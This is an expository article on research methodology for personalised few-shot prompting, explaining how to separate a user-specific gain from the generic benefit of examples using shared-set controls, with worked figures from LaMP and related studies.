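# Personalised and non-personalised few-shot prompting: how to tell whether a language model uses a person's preferences or just benefits from examples

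## What is being compared, and what a gain could mean

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples into a language model's prompt before the question. In the personalised form, the examples are one person's past choices, and the goal is to predict that person's next choice or write something they would like. In the non-personalised form, every user gets the same examples. Personalised prompts often score better than prompts with no examples. This may be because the model has picked up the person's tastes, but examples can also improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to whose examples they are.

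Suppose a person has compared pairs of chatbot replies and marked the one they liked better in each pair. A model must predict their choice in new pairs. With only an instruction, it gets, say, 50 out of 100 pairs right. When a researcher adds five of the person's earlier choices to the prompt, it gets 55 right. Those five choices may have shown the model what this person likes, but they may also have shown it the answer format, the subject matter, or what nearly everyone likes.

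He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, ran almost exactly this experiment. Their 32 trained annotators compared pairs of replies for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or for both, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task; 40 of these served as a pool of possible examples and the other 60 as the test. With no examples, four language models matched the annotator's label on average 49.6% of the time for helpfulness and 45.2% for harmlessness, where blind guessing would get a third. With one to eight of the annotator's own judgments in the prompt, the averages were 50.1% and 48.9%. So the gain was half a point on one task and 3.7 points on the other. (Adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their judgments took the averages to 53.7% and 50.5%.)

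The target user is the person whose answers the model has to predict, or whom it has to satisfy. The donor is the person whose examples are in the prompt, and can be the target user or someone else.

### How examples get into the prompt

In-context learning means that a model does better at a task because of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the standard terms: zero-shot means an instruction and no examples, one-shot means one example, and few-shot means as many as fit in the prompt, which for GPT-3 was typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage that doesn't involve personal preferences, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot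 examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. Such a pattern can help whether or not it is specific to one person.

In work on personalisation, the examples come from a profile, which is the stored record of a user's past inputs and answers, or a text summary of that record. A profile is often too long to include in full, so a retrieval step picks the few entries most relevant to the new question, by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Researchers then score the model against held-out answers, which are the target user's answers that they keep out of the prompt so that the model can't copy them.

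Retrieval makes the source of a gain harder to identify. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a retrieved profile entry is about the same subject as the question, demonstrates the task, and comes from the target user.

### The LaMP benchmark

Many experiments in this field use LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a public collection of tasks that Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LaMP*. A user in LaMP is a person whose writing is on record, such as a journalist, a researcher or an Amazon reviewer. Each test item has an input, the answer the user actually gave or wrote, and the user's profile without that item. For product rating, the input is the text of a review, the answer is its star rating from 1 to 5, and the profile holds the same person's other reviews and ratings, 188 on average.

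The tasks that recur most are these:

- News categorisation: pick one of 15 categories for a journalist's article, given the journalist's other articles and their categories.
- Movie tagging: pick which of 15 tags a user gave a film, given other films that the user tagged.
- Product rating, as above.
- Headline and title writing: write the headline of a news article or the title of a research paper. The usual score is ROUGE, which counts the words that the model's version shares with the author's.

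These tasks are personal in different senses. A film tag depends at least partly on how someone sees the film, while the category of a news article depends more on the journalist's beat than on any preference in the ordinary sense.

The name "LaMP-2" refers to two different tasks. It was news categorisation in the 2023 version of the benchmark and is movie tagging in the later version by Salemi and colleagues. Both tasks have 15 labels and are scored by accuracy, so readers can't tell from a row of results alone which one the researchers ran. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) and *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) avoid the problem by writing LaMP-2N for news and LaMP-2M for movies. Elsewhere, the name usually means news in older work and movies in newer work, but the date is not a reliable guide. *Less Is Personal* (2026)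 uses LaMP-2 for movie tagging, while *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for news and says so.

### Splitting the gain in two

Write s_u(E) for the score a model gets on user u's held-out answers when its prompt contains the examples E. Any measure will do as long as higher is better; for an error measure, flip the sign. Then s_u(own) is the score with the target user's own examples and s_u(none) the score with no examples and no information about the user. Let s_u(shared) be the score with one fixed set of examples that every user gets, known as the shared-set control. The total gain from a person's own examples splits like this:

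s_u(own) − s_u(none) = [s_u(shared) − s_u(none)] + [s_u(own) − s_u(shared)]

The first bracket is the generic example effect, the improvement from examples that aren't the target user's. The second is the user-specific gain, the further improvement from using the target user's own examples. Researchers usually report both as averages over many users.

The equation holds for any set of shared examples, even a badly chosen one, because s_u(shared) is added once and subtracted once. The choice of set changes only the size of the two bracketed terms.

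In the LaMP experiments on writing email subject lines, Salemi and colleagues trained a small model, FlanT5-base, on the task and gave it one example at a time. They drew the comparison example at random from all users' profiles instead of using one fixed set, but the gain can be split in the same way. The ROUGE-1 score was 0.379 with no example, 0.473 with a random email from anyone, and 0.486 with a random email from the target user. The total gain is 0.107, of which 0.094 (nearly nine tenths) is generic and 0.013 is user-specific. The user-specific part comes from a single run, so it could easily be noise.

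Retrieving the most relevant of the target user's own emails instead raised the score to 0.586. This is 0.113 higher than with a random email from anyone, but the difference may not all be user-specific, because only the user's email was chosen for relevance. Measuring how much of the extra 0.100 is personal would require a comparison with relevant emails by other people.

The generic effect can also be negative. On movie tagging, the same model had an accuracy of 0.468 with no example, 0.442 with a random example from anyone, and 0.497 with a random example from the target user. The total gain of 0.029 therefore combines a generic loss of 0.026 with a user-specific gain of 0.055. He and colleagues' results may show a similar pattern. On the helpfulness items that more than one annotator had judged, the models were right 51.5% of the time with the target user's examples and 47.1% with other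 annotators' examples. The 47.1% is below the 49.6% they reached with no examples, but the comparison is rough because the 49.6% covers all the items.

A negative generic effect makes the user-specific gain harder to interpret. If a stranger's examples mislead the model, part of that gain comes from the harm those examples did, and that part is weak evidence of how much the target user's own examples help.

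Romanova and colleagues' results on news categorisation show most clearly how far the split can move. They kept one model fixed and changed only whose past articles it received, six at a time. A small trained module compressed the articles into eight vectors. When they instead gave an untrained model the histories as plain text, the conditions ranked in the same order. The table gives the split, in percentage points of accuracy, for three sets of comparison examples.

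| Comparison examples | Generic example effect | User-specific gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random other user's articles | −5.3 | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| A similar user's articles | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Articles from several other users, matched on category and text | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

For the same total gain, the user-specific gain is 10.1 points in one row and 0.9 in another. About half of the 10.1 points arises because the random history lowers the score. A stranger's articles are usually about other subjects, so using them in place of the user's own changes the topic as well as the person.

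Even the "none" condition involves a choice of baseline model. The 4.8-point gain is measured against a model that was trained with histories and then tested without them. Against a second model, trained without histories, the gain was 2.3 points. A model that was never trained with histories shouldn't have this problem, which is one advantage of studying plain prompting.

### Three claims of rising strength

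People who report that personal examples improved a score may mean that examples help, that information about preferences helps, or that this individual's information helps more than a similar person's would. The difference matters because a developer who finds that a shared set of examples works just as well has no reason to store anyone's history.

A comparison with a no-examples (zero-shot) condition can show that examples help, but not that the model uses the person's preferences. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 users, each a different weighted mix of ten reward models (programs that score how good a reply is), and had a small Llama model write a reply for each user. The prompt held one, three or five examples from the user's past preferences on similar questions. In one condition, every example was the reply the user had liked least out of eight, labelled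 as the favourite. The model still did better than with no examples. Zollo and colleagues' explanation is that all eight replies came from stronger models, so even a disliked reply was a sample of better writing.

To test whether information about preferences helps, one has to vary what an example reveals about preference and keep the rest of the example fixed. The same experiment did this by changing only the label on the least-liked replies, and the model did better with the correct label than with the false one. A false label may do harm of its own, though, so the difference may not be purely the benefit of a correct one. Comparing the target user's examples with a shared set is a rougher test, because the two sets will usually differ in subject matter too.

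A preference can also be useful without being individual. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that nearly all users share some preferences, such as for a friendly and helpful tone, while other preferences differ from person to person or from one occasion to the next. They write the value of a reply as r(x, y, u), a function of the input x, the reply y and the user u. If r hardly varies with u, anyone's choices will teach the model about as much as the target user's.

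Testing the claim about the individual therefore requires a matched swap, in which the replacement examples come from other users but resemble the originals in topic, length, relevance or labels. In a study by He and colleagues, examples from an annotator's own judgments beat those from other annotators by 4.4 points on helpfulness and 2.8 on harmlessness, which is decent evidence against the idea that any annotator's examples would do. But they averaged over all the other annotators available for each item, so an annotator with similar leanings might have done just as well. Wu and colleagues controlled for topic by retrieving relevant entries from other people's profiles. Those entries improved on the no-examples condition in two of six LaMP tasks and did worse in the other four, whereas relevant entries from the target user helped in almost all of them. But Wu and colleagues also didn't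 choose the other people for their similarity to the target user.

Matching examples on topic also matters because a mismatch can favour other users' examples. When Zollo and colleagues gave each simulated user a history of five random, possibly irrelevant questions, on-topic examples from similar users slightly outperformed the user's own.

A single dataset can support the weakest claim without supporting the strongest. In a small movie-tagging trial, Romanova and colleagues tested 692 items from users who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 45.1% with the history hidden, 50.0% with the target user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 49.6% with a random user's. Histories clearly helped, by almost five points, but whose history it was made no visible difference. This was one training run, so a small individual effect could have gone undetected.

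The user-specific gain depends on how similar the donor is to the target user, and there is no natural level of similarity to choose. A donor who matched the user in every respect would have made the same choices, so the gain would be zero by construction. With a random donor, the gain reflects every difference between two strangers, including their subjects. Any result about the individual falls between these extremes, and interpreting it requires knowing how close the donors were.

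## What a person's examples carry besides preferences

Suppose a shopper has written five headphone reviews, each with a star rating, and a model must predict the rating of a sixth review. The first five can improve the prediction in at least seven ways, most of which have nothing to do with how this shopper differs from others.

| What the examples supply | In the headphone case | What takes it out of the comparison |
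|---|---|---|
| Output format | The examples end in a bare digit, so the model writes "4" and not a sentence about a satisfied customer | Restricting the output to valid answers, or an exact instruction and a scorer that reads every reasonable format |
| Meaning and range of the scale | 5 is the best rating and there are no half stars | Stating the scale in every prompt |
| Label frequencies | Four of the five ratings are 5s, so the model leans towards 5 | Comparison examples with the same ratings |
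| Subject matter | An earlier review has nearly the same complaint about the same kind of product | Other people's reviews of similar products |
| Demonstration of the task | The rating is the shopper's verdict on the product, not a mark for how well the review is written | Any set of correct examples, including one that all users share |
| Preferences most people share | The shopper marks down headphones that broke within a week | Ratings by other people who faced similar products |
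| The individual's own preferences | The shopper takes off two stars for late delivery, where most buyers take off none | Another person's examples that match in every respect above |

To rule something out as the cause of a difference in score, a researcher includes it in both prompts. Replacing the shopper's examples with perfectly matched ones from someone else would change only the last row, so the drop in score would measure that row's effect. Real replacements nearly always change several rows at once.

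### Whether the labels have to be right

Much of the case that examples help in generic ways goes back to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and in most cases the models still did clearly better than with no examples.

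Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the models benefited a good deal from the subject matter and the list of possible answers, but rather little from the pairing of each text with its correct label.

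Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found a larger role for the pairing of inputs with labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks. Eight correctly labelled examples raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%, while eight examples with systematically flipped labels lowered it to 52.8%. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.4% with no examples to 47.4% with flipped labels.

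Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a larger model just as easy to redirect in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They had models sort political texts into categories, and swapped the labels in the examples without changing the texts. On reports of political violence, the score of Llama-3.3-70B (a weighted F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.806 to 0.430, even though the prompt still contained the correct definition of every category.

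These results don't flatly contradict the 2022 ones, because flipped labels differ from random ones. A model that already knows the task can ignore random labels, which are mostly noise, whereas flipped labels teach a consistent but wrong rule. Model size also seems to matter. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave four sizes of one model family, Qwen3, twelve examples with the label words swapped, so that sentences about animals carried the label "food". The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was evenly split between the label that the examples called for and the one that fitted the word's meaning. The 8-billion-parameter model favoured the examples' label by almost three to one.

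Examples still help in generic ways. In spotting duplicate questions, Krishna Kumar's model scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with correctly labelled examples and 71.6% with flipped labels, so most of the gain can't have come from the labels being correct.

How much of this carries over to personal examples depends on what a model could know without them. It can tell from the text whether a film review is positive, so a wrong label needn't mislead it. It can't tell from a product description whether a particular shopper forgives late delivery, and there the pairing of past inputs with past answers may be its only evidence. The low cost of random labels in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to preference prediction. (The models in these newer experiments are all open ones of at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest models of late 2026.)

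### Which labels appear, and how often

A model can also treat the labels in the examples as the only permitted answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave four models examples labelled only with five short nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". Likewise, if a person's retrieved films carry only three of the 15 possible tags, a model may rarely predict the other twelve. Listing all the tags in the prompt should help, but may not fully offset the examples' effect.

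Label frequencies can have an equally crude effect. When all eight of Liu's examples carried the label "cat", six small models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, against 51 to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B scored 0% with eight "cat" labels but 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog". These were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. In one instruction-tuned model, putting the examples in its normal chat format reduced the loss in accuracy to 18 points, so the effect on an ordinary chatbot is probably milder.

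The effect is also milder when the labels are merely unbalanced. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues had models classify the emotion in tweets, only 9% of which were optimistic. They compared randomly drawn examples with the same number spread evenly over the emotions. The even spread raised the F1 score for optimism from 0.439 to 0.497 in Mixtral-8x7B, but only from 0.619 to 0.628 in Llama-3.3-70B.

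Balancing the labels in a person's examples hides their real rating habits, such as a shopper's tendency to give five stars nine times out of ten. It is usually better to leave the person's examples alone and give the comparison examples the same labels. This removes a real individual difference from the comparison, which is how harshly the person rates. But their average rating alone would convey that difference just as well, and few people would say that a model that had picked up only the average had modelled the person's taste.

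### Subject matter and shared preferences

Retrieval makes the effect of subject matter especially strong, because similar items tend to have similar labels. When Mishra and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on the reports of political violence, it scored 0.548 with category definitions alone and 0.774 when they added the 20 most similar labelled reports. Taking the most common label among those 20 reports, without a language model, achieved 93% of that improvement. On sentences from party manifestos, the equivalent figure was about 75%. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison in the study.

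Anyone with a set of profiles can run the same vote. A vote over the target user's retrieved entries shows how much of the gain requires no language model, and a vote over equally relevant entries from other people shows how much comes from the subject matter.

Shared preferences are harder to separate out, because the target user does hold them. Where several people have judged the same items, a useful check is to predict each person's answer from what most of the others chose, and to look separately at the items on which people disagree. If the person's own examples have an advantage only on items where everyone agrees, that advantage is hard to attribute to individual taste.

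### Separating the person from the subject

Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to separate these routes in 2024, using six LaMP tasks. Their main model was Flan-T5-base, which has 250 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They trained it separately for each kind of prompt, and each prompt held one profile entry. The design crossed the source of the entry (the target user or the pool of all users) with how it was chosen (at random or as the most relevant to the question).

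Relevant entries from the general pool helped on only two tasks, movie tagging and scholarly titles. On most tasks they did worse than a random entry from the target user, and the target user's relevant entries did best on almost every task. Wu and colleagues concluded that personal information matters more than topical relevance, and that relevance helps only when combined with personal information.

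The design doesn't quite support that conclusion. To keep the comparison fair, they searched for relevant entries in a random pool no larger than an average profile, which for headlines meant 287 articles. But one journalist's articles cluster on a few beats, while a random pool is spread over all of them, so the best match in the journalist's own profile was probably closer in subject than the best match in the pool.

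The pattern also depends somewhat on the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, without further training, entries from the general pool helped with citation choice and scholarly titles but no longer with movie tagging. The target user's entries still helped on most tasks, but less than they did with the trained model.

Their second experiment drew the input of an example from one source and its answer from another, so a headline might follow an article it didn't belong to. The sources were a random entry from anyone, a random entry from the target user, and a relevant entry from the target user. On the headline task, when the input was always a relevant article by the journalist, a random headline from anyone gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.142 and a random headline by the same journalist gave 0.153. Neither headline belonged to the article above it,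 so correct pairing can't explain the difference. With the journalist's own random headline as the answer, a relevant article by the journalist did no better as the input (0.153) than a random one (0.155).

Wu and colleagues found broadly the same on movie tagging and scholarly titles. Most of the benefit came from the answers, and it made little difference whether each answer was paired with its own input. Product rating was the exception, which they suggest is because a headline or tag is informative by itself, while a "4" is uninformative until one sees what was rated.

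Their figures for scholarly titles fit this summary less well. Using a random paper by the target user as the example, with its correct title, scored 0.421. When they kept the abstract but took the title from two other sources, one of them a random paper by anyone, the scores were 0.428 and 0.445. So a stranger's title did at least as well as the person's own. The differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that authorship mattered on this task.

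The finding that the user's answers matter most can also be interpreted in several ways. A random headline by the same journalist is more likely than one by someone else to share the new article's subject, as well as the journalist's style. In a further test, Wu and colleagues left out the inputs and gave the model only the person's past answers. Except in product rating, this worked at least as well as giving complete entries. It also left room for more answers, which raised the F1 score on movie tagging from 0.571 to 0.626. But a list of someone's past tags, without the films, can convey only which tags the person uses and how often. This pattern may well be individual, but it doesn't show which films the person finds funny. Tests that keep a person's questions and change only the answers avoid some of this ambiguity.

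The order of the entries also matters. Putting the most relevant headline examples first instead of last raised ROUGE-L from 0.140 to 0.148, nearly as much as using the journalist's own headline instead of anyone's. Each replacement in a swap should therefore take the position of the entry it replaces.

### Output format and the validity check

Examples can help a model by showing it the expected answer format. This effect should be the easiest to control for, but researchers often overlook it. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a clear case in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. Common scoring programs took the last number in a model's output as its answer. With no examples, models often put the answer in a marked box, as instructed, and the programs misread it. Worked examples therefore seemed to improve the models' reasoning. Once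 Cheng and colleagues made the program read the box, recent models did as well or better with no examples. Only some older or very small models still benefited from examples.

A model can learn the output format from examples even when they have the wrong labels. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take audio as input and paired each clip with another clip's label, and the share of outputs in the required format didn't change. A stranger's examples can therefore teach the format as well as the target user's.

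Examples can also make the format of a model's answers worse, and how much worse depends on whose examples they are. Romanova and colleagues, whose main experiments concern news categorisation, also gave an untrained model product-rating histories as plain text. With no history, the model's predicted ratings differed from the actual ones by an average of 0.745 stars (the mean absolute error). The error rose to 1.032 with the target user's own history and to 1.574 with a random user's.

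Most of the apparent difference between these figures came from outputs that weren't valid ratings. Among outputs that were valid ratings from 1 to 5, the error stayed between 0.666 and 0.719 in every condition. The share of numeric outputs fell from 97.3% to 90%, and some of the numbers were probably off the scale too, because the average error would reach only about 1.05 even if every non-numeric output counted as an error of four stars. If invalid outputs aren't separated out, histories appear to make predictions worse, and a person's own history appears better than a stranger's by 0.542 stars. A researcher who ran only the random-user swap would report a large user-specific gain.

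When Romanova and colleagues used a model trained on the task, 99.9% of its outputs were in range and the effect disappeared. The error was 0.436 with the user's own history, 0.446 with a random user's, and 0.447 with the history hidden.

Studies therefore have to report the share of valid outputs beside accuracy for each condition. Romanova and colleagues count an output as valid only if it exactly matches one of the permitted labels, ignoring surrounding spaces. The scoring program also needs checking. Before Romanova and colleagues audited theirs, an error lowered one model's score on a subset of the news task from 77.5% to 73.0%. Another model's score was correct at 83.75%, so the gap between the two appeared to be 10.75 points instead of 6.25.

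Dropping invalid outputs and scoring the rest solves only part of the problem, because each condition is then scored on a different set of items. Krishna Kumar scored accuracy this way. On a news-topic task, the model's accuracy with no examples was 76.0%, but this excluded the 12.9% of answers that matched no label. Counting them as wrong would lower the accuracy to about 66%. A fairer comparison uses only the items on which both conditions produced a valid answer, and reports how many items were excluded.

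## One fixed set of examples for every user

The shared-set control gives every target user the same few examples. These examples can teach a model the answer format, the scale and the subject without giving it any information about the user.

### Building the set

Suppose the own-examples condition puts five of each shopper's past reviews and ratings in the prompt. To build the control, a researcher:

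1. sets aside some people who won't be test users and draws five reviews from their histories;
2. labels each review with a rating;
3. freezes the reviews, the ratings and their order;
4. puts this block into every target user's prompt, where the user's own reviews would otherwise go.

If the donors in step 1 were also test users, some target users would get their own answers back. A researcher who tries several sets and keeps the best one needs a third group to try them on. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used three such groups to search for one instruction that would turn any user's history into a useful description. They developed the instruction on one group, selected the best version on a second group of 30 users, and tested it on 200 others. On a LaMP categorisation task, scores were about 9 points higher in the selection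 group than in the test group, a gap they attribute to overfitting.

The order of the examples needs to be fixed because order alone can change the score. When Szczęsny and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score for detecting sarcasm ranged from 0.706 to 0.778.

The examples' labels must also be the same for every user. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what people want a robot to do, uses the same 20 example scenarios for all participants but labels them with each participant's own preferences, so this is an own-examples condition. A baseline's name can also be misleading. *HYDRA* (2024) lists a prompt with random items from "user behavior history" as "non-personalized", but this is also an own-examples condition if the history is the target user's.

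Everything else should equal the own-examples condition:

- Number and length: five reviews against five, with similar word counts.
- Format: raw examples against raw examples, or a summary against a summary. In *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026), accuracy on a 15-label LaMP task was 64.5% with no user information, 66.5% with a written description of a random user, and about 75% with an equally long description of the target user. Retrieved examples from the target user reached 76.0 to 76.5%, but comparing those with the random user's description would change the format as well as the person.
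- Position: the same place in the prompt.
- Label balance: the same mix of answers as in the users' own sets, on average.
- Instruction wording: a sentence such as "Here are this user's past ratings" would be false in the control, so both prompts need a neutral one, such as "Here are some past ratings".
- Model settings: the same model version, temperature and output limit.

A fixed set can match only the average label balance across users, so the gain from a user's own examples still includes the effect of how generously that person rates. This effect can be large. In *Adapting LLM Predictions in In-Context Learning with Data Priors* (Chiyah-Garcia, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), four fairly small models predicted star ratings from review texts, with three random reviews as examples. Adding one sentence with the reviewer's average past rating lowered the error by 11% on average. A deliberately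 wrong average lowered it by only about 1%, so most of the benefit came from having the correct number. On rating tasks, it is therefore worth also testing the shared set with the user's average rating added. If the user's own examples still do better, the model has probably learned more from them than how generously the user rates.

### Whose answers to use as labels

There are three obvious ways to label the shared items, and they leave different things in the user-specific gain.

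| Labels | What the set shows the model | What stays in the user-specific gain |
|---|---|---|
| The majority answer to each item | How most people answer | Mainly how the target user differs from most people |
| One real person's answers | One consistent taste, quirks included | The target user's taste, any shared preferences that the donor lacks, and any harm from the donor's quirks |
| A different person's answer to each item | A mixture of tastes and standards | The target user's taste, some shared preferences, and the benefit of examples that are consistent with one another |

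*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on when models can replace human annotators, uses a few-shot prompt containing four randomly drawn items, each with the answer most annotators gave.

A majority-labelled set is usually a stricter comparison than a randomly chosen person's set, because it also shows the model what most people prefer. Suppose four in five people consistently prefer the shorter of two replies. Every majority label will favour the shorter reply, but a randomly chosen person has a one-in-five chance of favouring the longer one. If the control set came from someone who favours longer replies, a preference that the target user shares with most people would be mistaken for a personal one.

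Majority labels have two drawbacks. They require several people to have answered the same items. A LaMP item normally has only one user's answer, so a shared set for LaMP has to use examples from one user or a mixture of users. Majority answers also vary less than individual people's answers, because a rare answer seldom wins a vote. The researcher may have to choose items deliberately so that the set includes some one-star and two-star ratings.

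### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts people's choices correctly 60% of the time with no examples, 68% with the same examples for everyone, and 71% with each person's own examples. Of the 11-point total gain, 8 points (68 − 60) are the generic example effect and 3 points (71 − 68) are the user-specific gain. If a paper reported only the 60% and 71% figures, readers might credit all 11 points to the person's preferences.

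Even the 3 points are an upper limit, because they include any other advantage of the user's own examples, such as a closer match in subject. The limit assumes that the shared set has no advantages of its own. If the shared examples were unusually clear, the user's data could be worth more than 3 points.

The labels also affect the measured gain. If the same shared items scored 68% with majority labels but only 65% with one stranger's answers, using the stranger's set as the baseline would raise the user-specific gain from 3 points to 6. The extra 3 points would come from shared taste or the stranger's quirks, not from the target user's preferences.

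### Studies that run all three conditions

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare all three conditions: no examples, one fixed set of examples for every user, and each user's own examples. The only non-personalised baseline in *FaST* (2025) is a model with no examples. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B without examples to the same model with 1 to 16 of the user's own, and ROUGE-L rises from 0.134 to 0.166. That rise could come from the user's style or just from having more examples. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports that even randomly chosen entries from a user's history beat no history, and takes this as a sign that user preferences matter. The result can't show this because there is no comparison with a set of examples shared by all users.

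Work on fine-tuning uses an equivalent control. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) trains one small add-on to the model's weights on all training users together, as a baseline that any useful personal version should beat. *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025), on predicting which terms a reader will consider jargon, trains a comparison model on the same number of examples, drawn from everyone except the target reader.

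*PersonaAgent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all three prompting conditions on four LaMP tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its non-personalised few-shot prompt stands in for the shared set, and its own-examples prompt contains four entries retrieved from the user's profile. The first three rows below show accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the average error in stars, with the signs of the effects flipped so that a positive number is an improvement.

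| Task | No examples | Non-personalised examples | Own examples | Generic example effect | User-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News categorisation | 66.0 | 38.8 | 74.2 | −27.2 | 35.4 |
| Movie tagging | 38.7 | 28.3 | 42.7 | −10.4 | 14.4 |
| Citation choice | 77.2 | 78.0 | 71.5 | 0.8 | −6.5 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.018 | −0.036 |

On news, 27.2 points of the 35.4-point user-specific gain come from the harm done by the comparison examples, and only 8.2 from the improvement over no examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that few-shot examples irrelevant to the user's preferences often do worse than none, and that this underscores the importance of personalisation. By contrast, when Romanova and colleagues gave their model a random stranger's articles, its accuracy on news fell by only 5.3 points.

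Accuracy may have fallen to 38.8% because the examples showed only a few of the 15 categories. The F1 score fell more steeply than accuracy, from 0.386 to 0.145, as one would expect if the model used too few categories.

On the other two tasks, the user's own examples did worse than either alternative. For citations, this is likely because the examples, unlike ordinary few-shot examples, don't demonstrate the task. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* points out that the history consists of papers the user has published, while the question is which paper they would cite. The −6.5 points may therefore reflect the format of the examples more than the person.

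### Four ways the comparison fails

The news result shows what a single unlucky set can do to the split. The remedy is to draw several sets and report the spread as well as the average. Szczęsny and colleagues ran every configuration ten times, with numbered random seeds, and reused the same ten draws when they compared orderings. A shared-set control can do the same, using each draw for all target users. (How to turn the spread into an uncertainty estimate is a matter for the statistics.)

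A subtler failure is retrieval mismatch, where the researcher picks the user's own examples to suit each question but keeps the shared set fixed. *Democratizing Large Language Models* has a version of this mismatch. It tested a Llama-2-7B model trained on the tasks, using the 100 people with the longest histories as test users. Accuracy on movie tagging was 47.8% with no example, 49.9% with a random entry from all users' histories, and 58.7% with the target user's most relevant entry. Both the person and the selection method changed between the last two conditions, so the 8.8-point gain may not be entirely user-specific.

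Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much relevance can matter. It retrieved examples only from the 100 entries in each user's history that were least relevant to the question. For scholarly titles, the ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.505 to 0.475, about the same as with no example (0.476) or a random entry (0.478), so the user's own papers didn't help when they were off-topic. For paraphrasing tweets, the score fell from 0.571 to 0.543 but stayed above the 0.524 of a random entry. This test was milder because these users had only about 121 tweets on average, so the restriction removed only the most relevant fifth or so.

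Researchers can fix the mismatch in two ways. They can drop retrieval from both conditions and compare a random, fixed selection of the user's own entries with the fixed shared set. Or they can use retrieval in both conditions, by pooling entries from people outside the test group and running the same retriever on that pool for each question, with the same number of examples. The shared examples then change from question to question, but the choice doesn't depend on who the target user is.

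The size of the pool affects the result. A small pool that covers many subjects will usually contain poorer matches than the user's own profile, as probably happened in Wu and colleagues' experiments, while a very large one may contain better matches. *ClusterRAG* (2026) describes a film whose correct tag was "violence". With only the target user's entries, the model answered "action", the more frequent tag in that user's history. Given an entry from a similar user about a film with much the same kind of violence, it answered correctly. This is a single case, but it shows that other people's entries can help more than the user's own simply because their subject is closer. Researchers should therefore report how relevant the retrieved entries from the user and from the pool were, or choose pool entries about as relevant as the user's own. *Less Is Personal* does the latter and also matches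 on length and, where available, date.

A shared set can also come from the wrong domain. Five restaurant reviews will teach a model that ratings run from 1 to 5, but not that a broken headband is a serious fault in headphones. The user's own headphone reviews would then get credit for knowledge that any headphone buyer could supply. To avoid this, the researcher should draw the shared items from the same task and mix of subjects as the test questions. If users specialise, as journalists do, one fixed set per subject, the same for every user, works better than a single set for all subjects.

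The last failure biases the comparison against personal data. Researchers tend to put clear, well-written items in a shared set, while real histories contain slips, duplicates and ratings that the person gave in a bad mood. This lowers the measured benefit of the person's own data and can even make that benefit negative. It is fairer to draw both sets at random from the same kind of records and clean them by the same rules. A curated set is still worth testing as an additional condition, because a company that chooses not to store histories would presumably curate its examples.

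### Audit: YNTP-100

For *YNTP-100*, Ding and Ito (2025) collected five days of chat between 100 people and characters played by a language model. The task is to predict what each person replied on the fifth day. Few-shot prompting with the person's exchanges from the first four days did much better than zero-shot prompting on several measures.

But the two prompts differ in more than the examples. The zero-shot prompt in the paper's appendix contains the setting and the new message, with no information about the person. (The methods section mentions a brief user description, which would make it a different baseline.) The few-shot prompt adds the four days of history and tells the model to imitate the person's tone, formality, punctuation and especially the length of their replies.

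For Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, the clearest improvement was in length, the one feature that the new instruction singled out. Length similarity, the length of the shorter reply divided by that of the longer, rose from 0.121 to 0.621. Lexical variety, the share of different words in a reply, rose from 0.605 to 0.901, but it tends to rise when replies get shorter. Similarity to the person's own past replies, the measure closest to personal style, went from 0.426 to 0.417, so it didn't improve.

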